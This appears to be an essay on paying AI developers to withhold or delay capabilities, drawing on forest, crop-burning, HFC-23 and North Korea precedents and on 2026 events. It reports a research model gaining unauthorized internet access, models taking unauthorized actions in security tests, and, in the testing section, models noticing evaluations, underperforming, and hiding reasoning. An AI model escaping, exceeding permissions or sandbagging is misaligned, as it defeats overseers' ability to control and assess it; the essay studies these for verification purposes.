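Farmers given an advance had only 400 to 600 rupees an acre at stake, yet more of them complied than farmers with 1,600 rupees at stake. This is a puzzle for the simple theory of the payment contract, in which an unconditional advance gives no incentive to comply. One explanation is that the advance made farmers trust the promise of the remaining money. Suppose a farmer thinks there is an even chance that a promise of 800 rupees will be kept, which makes it worth 400 to him. If an advance of 200 rupees raises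 that chance to 80%, the remaining 600 rupees are worth 480. At the start of the trial, only 13% of farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and 7% said they entirely trusted charities. Their distrust had some basis. ThePrint's *With ban on stubble burning, Punjab farmers say full economic burden* reports that India's Supreme Court ordered a payment in 2019 for farmers who did not burn, and that farmers had yet to see the money.

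The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Farmers with the advance were 7 percentage points more likely to say that they had trusted the researchers to pay, but the advance did not work better for the farmers who had been most distrustful or shortest of cash. The result mostly doesn't apply to AI if the advance worked by relieving a shortage of cash, but it does if the advance worked by building trust, because a developer may also doubt that a government will still be willing to pay in a year.

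Even the better contract, with the advance, cost 4,050 rupees ($51) for each acre it saved from burning. That is five times the most a farmer on it could earn per acre, because most of the money went to farmers who burned anyway or would not have burned without the payment. It was still good value because the smoke is so harmful. In the version published in 2025, the cost per life saved is $3,600 to $5,400.

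The trial lasted one season, so it can't show what the farmers did in later years. Jack and colleagues also warn that if a larger program led many farmers to rent balers at once, rental prices would rise and the balers' owners would collect part of the money. Paying several AI developers to do safety work at the same time could similarly raise safety researchers' salaries, which would absorb part of the payments.

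The government has spent heavily on alternatives to stubble burning in Punjab and has provided 150,000 machines there since 2018. Nearly half of the state's farmers still burn some or all of their stalks, according to Kumar, Saboo and colleagues' *Behaviour Change Approaches to Tackle Stubble Burning at Scale* (2026). Official fire counts have fallen, but they may be misleading because burning patterns are changing and satellites miss some fires, according to CEEW's press release for the study, *Punjab Farmers Need Timely Nudges, Not Just Awareness, to Stop Stubble Burning* (2026).

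### Factories that made the waste they were paid to destroy

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sell those credits to polluters in rich countries. About a third of the credits went to just 19 projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme had no control group, but the monitoring reports that the factories had to publish show how they responded to the payments.

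The rules counted a ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so a factory received 11,700 credits for each ton it destroyed. The UNFCCC, the UN body that oversees the protocol, put the cost of destruction at less than $0.50 a credit. Credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, destroying a ton of the waste gas cost less than $6,000 and brought in more than €280,000. The CDM Methodologies Panel noted in *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

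The scheme's designers knew that factories might produce extra waste to earn credits for destroying it, so they excluded new factories and limited the credits of old ones based on their records from 2000 to 2004. A factory could claim credits for waste from no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year of that period. It could claim no more waste per ton of refrigerant than in its cleanest year, up to a maximum of 3%. Fixing the baseline at a past date is also an obvious defence against AI developers that exaggerate their plans.

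The factories treated the limits as targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports and found that most factories ran at or just above the highest waste ratio for which they could claim credits, although their ratios had varied much more before. One factory made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit for credits, then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached their limit.

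The most telling evidence comes from two factories that kept running after using up their credits for the year. Both then produced much less waste HFC-23 for each ton of refrigerant. One of them, in Changshu in China, could claim credits for HFC-23 waste of up to 1.64% of its refrigerant output, but its waste averaged 1.1% over five months without credits. In a factory making 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year, that difference is 54 tons of HFC-23, worth about €6 million in credits at €10 each. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concludes that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real. Two factories are a small sample, but each can be compared with itself before and after its credits ran out.

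Not every factory took advantage. In three, the waste ratio moved above and below the limit, and two made less refrigerant than they could have claimed for. Another started below its limit but ran above it in every later report, possibly because its managers had noticed they were missing out on money.

The scheme may have done no net harm to the climate. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated what 12 factories in China and Mexico would have emitted without it. A fixed baseline gives too many credits to a factory that would have become cleaner anyway, and too few to one that would have grown, because the factory then destroys some gas without earning credits for it. They judge it likely that these errors nearly cancelled out. Even so, buyers paid far more than the reductions cost. And if some of the factories' growth happened only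 because of the credits, the true baseline was lower and the scheme did worse than estimated.

A similar scheme in Russia had a worse record. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied chemical plants there. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas at two of them rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

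The CDM's board eventually tightened the rules, but the change did not apply to crediting periods already under way. One project in South Korea could still collect up to 4.3 million credits under the old method, according to a critical press release on PR Newswire. A long contract protects the seller if the payer changes its mind, but it also prevents the payer from correcting a mistake.

#### Why knowing the baseline may not be enough

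Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, argues that better information would not have solved the problem. Suppose a company could build a factory that would cause $10 million of climate damage, or $1 million if it destroyed its waste gas. Its best alternative investment would cause only $0.5 million. Without credits, the factory would be less profitable than the alternative, so the company wouldn't build it.

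The regulator knows this and announces that such a factory will get no credits. If the company builds it anyway, the regulator faces $10 million of damage if it refuses and $1 million if it pays. So it pays, and the company, expecting this, builds the factory. The climate ends up worse off than without the scheme. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the regulator can't get a company that always builds to stop.

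A payer facing a developer with a finished and dangerous model would be in the same position, because the developer would release the model if it weren't paid. Calel's argument is weaker where a government can ban the release, as governments could have banned HFC-23 emissions. Calel proposes ensuring that the payer can keep its promise not to pay, or replacing credits with direct grants for the equipment. Grants to AI developers would cover the cost of safeguards instead of buying restraint at a market price.

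### Forest projects that set their own baselines

In the voluntary carbon market, companies buy credits from projects that claim to prevent deforestation. The Ugandan researchers measured the baseline in villages that received no offer, but carbon project developers predicted it, usually from past deforestation in a comparison area they chose. The larger the predicted loss, the more credits they could sell.

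In 2023 Thales West and co-authors re-estimated the baselines of 26 such projects in six countries. For each project, they combined places without one into a comparison area with matching earlier deforestation, then compared later deforestation in the two. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but West's estimates supported about 5.4 million, or 6%. Defenders of the projects replied that the comparison areas did not face the same threats as the project land. That might explain part of the gap, but it would have to explain nearly all of it for the original claims to hold.

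The difference came from who estimated how many trees would otherwise have fallen, since anyone with satellite images could see how many were standing in both Uganda and these projects. A contract that lets an AI developer decide what it would have trained, and when, without the contract would have the same flaw, however good the inspectors. A payer could try West's method and build a comparison from other developers, but there are only a few, and they would probably change their own plans in response to the contract.

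### North Korea's frozen reactors

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It froze a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant for extracting the plutonium, and two much larger reactors under construction, and it let international inspectors monitor them all. In return it was to receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern reactors less suited to making weapons, which an international consortium aimed to deliver by 2003.

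During the eight-year freeze, North Korea acquired technology for enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The inspectors at Yongbyon were not looking for enrichment, and the agreement dealt with it only indirectly, through a promise to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted plutonium from the stored fuel and tested a bomb in 2006.

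Critics conclude that North Korea took the money and cheated. Supporters point out that it produced no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years and never finished the two large reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. Both are right about the facts. They disagree about whether a long delay on the main route to a bomb was worth paying for while North Korea was working on another. The payers' consortium was also years behind schedule with the new reactors and poured the first concrete only in August 2002, so North Korea had its own grounds for distrust.

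Inspectors who only count an AI developer's chips would similarly miss other routes to a capability. The Agreed Framework also left the stored fuel in North Korea, so the country could resume within months after the deal collapsed. A developer that pauses training but keeps its chips, data and staff could resume just as quickly.

### How closely these sellers resemble frontier developers

| Seller | Number of sellers | Payment compared with the cost of complying | What the payer could observe | Could anyone undo the harm? |
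|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan forest owners | Hundreds | About equal | Every tree, by satellite | Slowly, as trees regrow |
| Punjab farmers | Hundreds | Too low for most | Ash, for a few days | No, but each season is a new chance |
| HFC-23 factories | 19 projects | Many times higher | Reported waste, but not how much was needless | No, the gas lasts for centuries |
| Forest carbon projects | 26 in West's study | Varied | Trees, but not the baseline | Slowly, as trees regrow |
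| North Korea | One | Probably far below the value of a bomb | The frozen reactors, but not enrichment | Only by giving up the material |
| Frontier AI developers | A few | Unknown, possibly billions of dollars | Releases and perhaps large training runs, but little of the research | A company can shut off its own service, but can't recall published files |

The trials with the most reliable results took place in settings least like frontier AI. There are too few developers to choose by lottery which ones to pay, but a payer could switch payments on and off, as happened by accident in the case that exposed the HFC-23 factories. A foundation that buys incident reports could pay in randomly chosen months and have an auditor compare the reports with the developer's internal logs. Payment would have to depend on the date of the incident, because developers might otherwise hold reports back until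 a paid month. This wouldn't work for postponing a training run, which happens only once.

The right price seems to lie in a fairly narrow range. Paying farmers less than their costs had no effect, paying forest owners roughly their costs halved the loss of trees, and paying factories many times their costs encouraged them to make more waste. These cases differ in many other ways, so they don't prove a rule, but they are consistent with the theory. A frontier developer's cost of complying could be anywhere from a few million dollars to many billions, so a payer that guesses badly could pay far too little or far too much. Overpaying is more dangerous where the developer can increase the quantity it sells. It could easily invent more capabilities to shelve or more minor incidents to report, but it can sell each month of delay only once.

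Payers could check compliance most easily when they had a measurement that did not come from the seller. For HFC-23, scientists can estimate total emissions from the air itself. Their measurements matched the reported cuts between 2005 and 2010, when rich countries were paying for credits. China and India later announced their own programs to cut emissions. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these should have reduced global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead, measurements showed that emissions reached a record in 2018. Outsiders have no comparable way to check on AI models that a company keeps to itself.

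A payer loses more from a breach that is hard to reverse. When a Ugandan owner cut down trees in the second year, the payer kept the benefit of the first year and lost only the trees that fell. If an AI developer publishes a model's files, anyone can copy them, so a single breach can cancel everything the payer has bought. Selling access through the company's own servers is easier to reverse, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June. A contract could therefore set a modest penalty for opening a service early and a very large one for publishing the files.

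## Capabilities withheld or delayed in 2026, and at whose cost

Unlike the forest owners and factories, AI developers were not paid when they withheld or delayed capabilities in 2026. They did so several times, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government asked or ordered them to.

### What the developers chose to hold back

On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reports. The company withheld the model from sale and gave a preview version to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

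Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. The company's accounts don't help to check this. Revenue more than doubled while Mythos was mostly off the market, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the lost sales can't be measured, so a payer that offered to compensate for them would depend on the developer's own estimate.

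In September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, but that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A developer that can sell most of a model while withholding the dangerous part gives up much less revenue than one that shelves all of it, so a payer should find this kind of restraint cheaper to buy, provided that users can't get around the safeguards.

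Both companies also paused training after accidents. Altman said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It did not publish the cost of the September pause. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away, and it resumed once it had better controls.

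Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, Fortune (2026) reports. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic gave up the product work those engineers would have done.

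Amodei said Anthropic postponed pretraining for six weeks because it wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). By his account, no accident prompted the delay. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic described the delay as protection against theft of its weights and intellectual property. It warned investors that pauses in training could defer revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026).

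### What the government stopped

A Commerce Department export restriction in June led Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, and American customers lost access too. The models stayed offline for several weeks until the government lifted the restrictions, Nolan reports. Anthropic later warned investors that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" and could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but it published no figure for the sales it lost. One company that lost access sued the government, arguing that the order went beyond what export-control law covers, according to SAN (2026).

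Later that month, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Altman to get other agencies' approval even for the limited release, SAN reports. Altman agreed, but told his staff that he didn't want to work this way in the long term.

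By July the government was also approving the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC it was not, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The difference matters legally, because a company that agreed to hold back has a weaker claim to compensation than one that the government forced to do so.

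In December the government reportedly tried to stop research as well as sales. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

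On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI replied in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

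Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two new attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, and the two companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now. The companies lost few sales by keeping their methods secret, so this was probably the cheapest restraint of the year.

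### An accord with no penalties and no pace

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that they committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

A signatory that breaks its commitments loses no payment and pays no fine, so it risks only its reputation. That risk may be enough to make companies comply with the audits, which cost little compared with a delay. A payer could strengthen the accord by rewarding companies that pass these audits, which they have already accepted.

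### What a payer would have added

Anyone paying for these measures would largely have been paying for things the developers did anyway. Stronger security protects a developer's most valuable property, and pausing after a model escapes protects the developer from another escape. Before the accord recommended similar steps, Anthropic had already committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

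Outsiders also misjudge what developers will do. After the October prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. A funder relying on thezvi's prediction might have paid for that wait a few weeks before Anthropic adopted it without payment.

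Developers' refusals are a better guide to what payment could add. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so paying Anthropic to stop all capability research would buy something it would not otherwise do. But the price would be enormous, and the company might refuse any offer.

The most promising purchase lies between these extremes. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14. Anthropic accepts that a longer wait would be useful and has shown that it won't bear the cost alone, so a payer could offer money for the 46 more days needed to reach 60. The payer would still need to know whether Anthropic planned to extend the experiment anyway.

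### The price of a month

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a month's delay costs. The company reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Average monthly revenue rose from $3.85 billion to $5.65 billion between the two quarters, an increase of about $0.6 billion per month.

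Profit is a poor starting point for this estimate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so a payer that offered to replace a month's average operating profit would offer nothing. What a delay costs the company is growth. If its next model arrives a month late, revenue will run behind the path it would have followed until the company catches up. The estimate rests on four assumptions:

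- Monthly revenue would have gone on growing by $0.6 billion a month.
- Delaying a training run by a month delays the finished model's release by a month.
- Some share of the growth, between a quarter and all of it, depends on the new model. Existing models account for the rest.
- Half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit. Computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of revenue. Some of that paid for research instead of serving customers, so a margin of 50% on extra sales seems reasonable.

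| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of growth that depends on the new model | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Months until revenue catches up | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Revenue lost | $0.45 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Profit lost | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

The estimated cost of a month in the middle column is $0.9 billion. A payer would probably have to offer more. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a breach and there was no fine, the payment needed to deter one would double to $1.8 billion. Few foundations could pay that for a month, but a government could.

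The real figure could be higher for several reasons. Customers who leave for a rival may never return. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, and needs fast revenue growth to pay for them. If a delay left a tenth of its computing idle, that alone would waste about $0.2 billion a month, though the company could use those chips to serve customers.

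Other evidence favors the low column. Anthropic's growth was already slowing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so its next model may bring in less than the last one did. Investors also didn't seem alarmed by the delay, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it (Parekh 2026, *AI*). That is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

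The estimate is for a postponed training run. A developer that shut down its whole service would lose all its revenue, which for Anthropic was $5.65 billion a month.

### What the delay buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That measures the delay against a competitor's lead. A payer worried about catastrophe cares more about when dangerous capabilities arrive, and by that measure six weeks does very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development:

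| Restraint | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Each new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

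These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. That figure is small because researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the training run that follows benefits. On the estimates above, Anthropic's six-week delay cost it between $0.3 billion and $5 billion, with a middle figure of about $1.2 billion. A payer that had bought the delay would have spent roughly half a billion dollars for each day that dangerous capabilities were postponed.

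A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which each helps to build the next. It should also cost the developer less, since the company can sell a new model to customers while its own researchers wait. Even so, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that waiting 60 days before researchers use each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. On those figures, the extra 46 days that a payer might buy from Anthropic would delay superintelligence by about three months.

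Their results and Lifland's come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't make either more reliable. The waiting periods also run throughout AI's takeoff, and if a payer signed up only one developer, a rival might reach the dangerous capability first.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than delay particular training runs. If the model is right, the limit is the better thing to pay for, because AI research continues while a training run is delayed. A payer could in theory pay for slower growth in capabilities, but the companies disagree about how to measure that.

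ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy techniques that American companies have already proved. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink at all. A slowdown may therefore help China less than its critics expect. But the American companies could still use the models they held back in their own research.

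### Must the government pay for restraint it compels?

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. An order not to sell or build something can count as a taking, but owners rarely win such cases. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action.

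Some of the precedents closely resemble an order to delay AI. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more useful work, and the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, although a long delay might be one.

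Allied-General Nuclear Services had a stronger case for compensation than most. It built a plant in South Carolina to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel before the government turned against commercial reprocessing, fearing it would help spread nuclear weapons. A federal appeals court still ruled against the company in 1988. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the same court decided that a company had no property right in importing rifles after the government revoked its permits. An AI developer that loses sales to an export restriction would face similar reasoning.

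A company that agrees to a request is in an even weaker position. To win, OpenAI would have to show that the government had left it no real choice over GPT-5.6. Companies are in a slightly better legal position on safety data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide health and safety data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had explicitly promised to keep confidential, but not for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing that the government might disclose it.

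Congress has provided for payment in one case that resembles withholding a capability. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Once the patent office tells the inventor that it would otherwise have granted the patent, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for secrecy, for damage caused by the order and any government use of the invention. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But the inventor must prove an actual loss, and the Court of Claims rejected speculative losses in *Constant v. United States* (1980).

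The act would rarely help an AI developer, because it covers only patent applications. Companies usually keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them, and they would not patent a trained model's weights. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order under the act on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order within months, after he protested publicly. Researchers later accepted a voluntary, unpaid system in which the NSA reviewed cryptography papers before publication.

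The government therefore has little legal obligation to pay for restraint, but it may still have reason to. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic findings promptly. If the government responds to such reports with bans and no compensation, the next developer will have a reason not to report its own. Congress could give developers a right like the one inventors have, so that a company ordered to withhold a model or a discovery could claim its losses. Limiting claims to proven losses would keep developers from profiting by producing alarming findings. But developers would then have the problem of proving what customers would have bought, as Anthropic would in pricing its restraint over Mythos.

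## Checking that a capability has really been withheld

A developer that wants payment for withholding a capability has to show that it really did so, which can be harder than showing what it lost. Proving that a model doesn't exist takes a complete search, and a developer can keep one on its own chips, on rented ones or with a subsidiary abroad. Inspectors who find nothing have learned only that the capability was not where they looked. How useful that is to a payer depends on whether the developer promised not to release a model, not to train one, or to keep some ability out of a model it has already built.

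### Watching for a release

A payer can check for a public release without visiting the company by reading its product pages, buying an account and searching the sites where developers post model files. A breach is also hard to hide, because the company can't earn money from a product that customers can't find.

The contract has to define what counts as a release. Anthropic kept Mythos off the market in the spring but gave a preview to selected organizations, and a payer worried about theft or misuse might count that as a release. A developer could also train a smaller model on the withheld model's answers and sell that. The payer therefore has to test the models the developer sells for the withheld ability, as well as check that the withheld model isn't on sale.

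Watching the market reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally. On December 4 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders can compare the two only because Anthropic chose to publish the chart. Tech Trenches observes that the products bringing in Anthropic's revenue arrived on schedule through the autumn. The company postponed a training run that nobody outside could see, and it is holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better misuse filters.

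### Looking for a training run

Training leaves physical traces. A run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for about a month if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That many chips need roughly 150 megawatts of power. Outsiders can see a building of that size and its power lines, but they can't see whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, which also uses electricity.

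The threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would be a poor limit to copy into a contract. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations in a single run, and often far less. A ban on larger runs would have allowed most of them. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 10,000 chips for a month, a small part of a frontier developer's fleet.

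Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some training methods yield more capability than others from the same amount of computing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This kind of training is especially hard for inspectors to spot because much of it consists of running the model, which looks a lot like serving customers.

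Inspectors need access to the developer's data centers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the AI Futures Project's plan for an AI pause between the United States and China. Under the plan, each country would declare its chips, inspectors would count them and audit the data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters. A payer could ask a single developer for the same access.

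Chips could also record evidence of how they are used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it is working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the records account for the snapshots. A snapshot that didn't match any declared run would reveal a secret one.

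Inspectors could check for a secret training run by examining a random sample of a developer's chips. Suppose the developer has a million chips and secretly trains on 10,000 of them. A sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run, and a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance. With no fine, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 95% would cut the required payment from $800 million to about $421 million. But the sample can't include chips the developer never declared, so inspectors would also need sales records from the chip makers and a way to find out about rented machines.

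They would also have to agree on which work counts. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research but exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what is exempt. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition meant to work even if companies relabel their work. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss a real one, and they ignore projects that use little computing. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave developers no room to use their spare computing for safety.

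Ignoring small projects makes the rule workable, but those projects are where researchers find better algorithms. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who wrote in a personal capacity that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A limit on computing would not stop this part of progress.

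### Testing what a finished model can do

A payer can find out whether an existing model has a capability only by testing it. A high score shows that the model has the capability. A low score may mean that it doesn't, that the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or badly chosen questions, or that it performed below its ability.

Later training can bring out abilities that testers missed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but further training made o1 far more capable than GPT-4o. A payer that had tested GPT-4o and concluded that OpenAI lacked the abilities of o1 would soon have been wrong. For a contract, the amount of extra work needed to give a model the forbidden ability may matter more than what the model can do on the day of the test.

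Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but testers can't easily rule that out, so good results are less reassuring. In Anthropic's own tests, larger models get better alignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that growing awareness of tests complicates those scores.

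Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial check. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger basic training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when asked to.

Testers can respond by asking to do more than question the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors train a model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. Kaplan says that a model's results can be predicted from its early training, so auditors could also compare the predicted results with the actual ones. A model that learned to predict text unusually well but scores like a much weaker one deserves a closer look.

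Even honest testing has become less precise. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks. These estimates have wide margins. In April, Understanding AI noted that METR's range for a single model ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a contract had banned releasing any model with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have told from that range whether releasing this model broke it.

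Test results also depend on the statistical method. When models can do nearly all of the tasks in a test, the result depends on a few hard ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If a developer were paid in proportion to its models' time horizons, that correction could have changed its payment by up to a fifth, even though the models were the same.

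A computer can mark most of METR's long tasks. Progress on work that requires judgment is slower and harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. This suggests that the models still lack an ability that matters for research. To detect when they acquire it, experts will have to read their work, which is slower and more open to dispute than automatic scoring.

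### Perplexity as a unit of capability

A payer that wants to pay for each unit of capability forgone needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI has proposed one. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They favored the same measure but suggested no way of enforcing the limits, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

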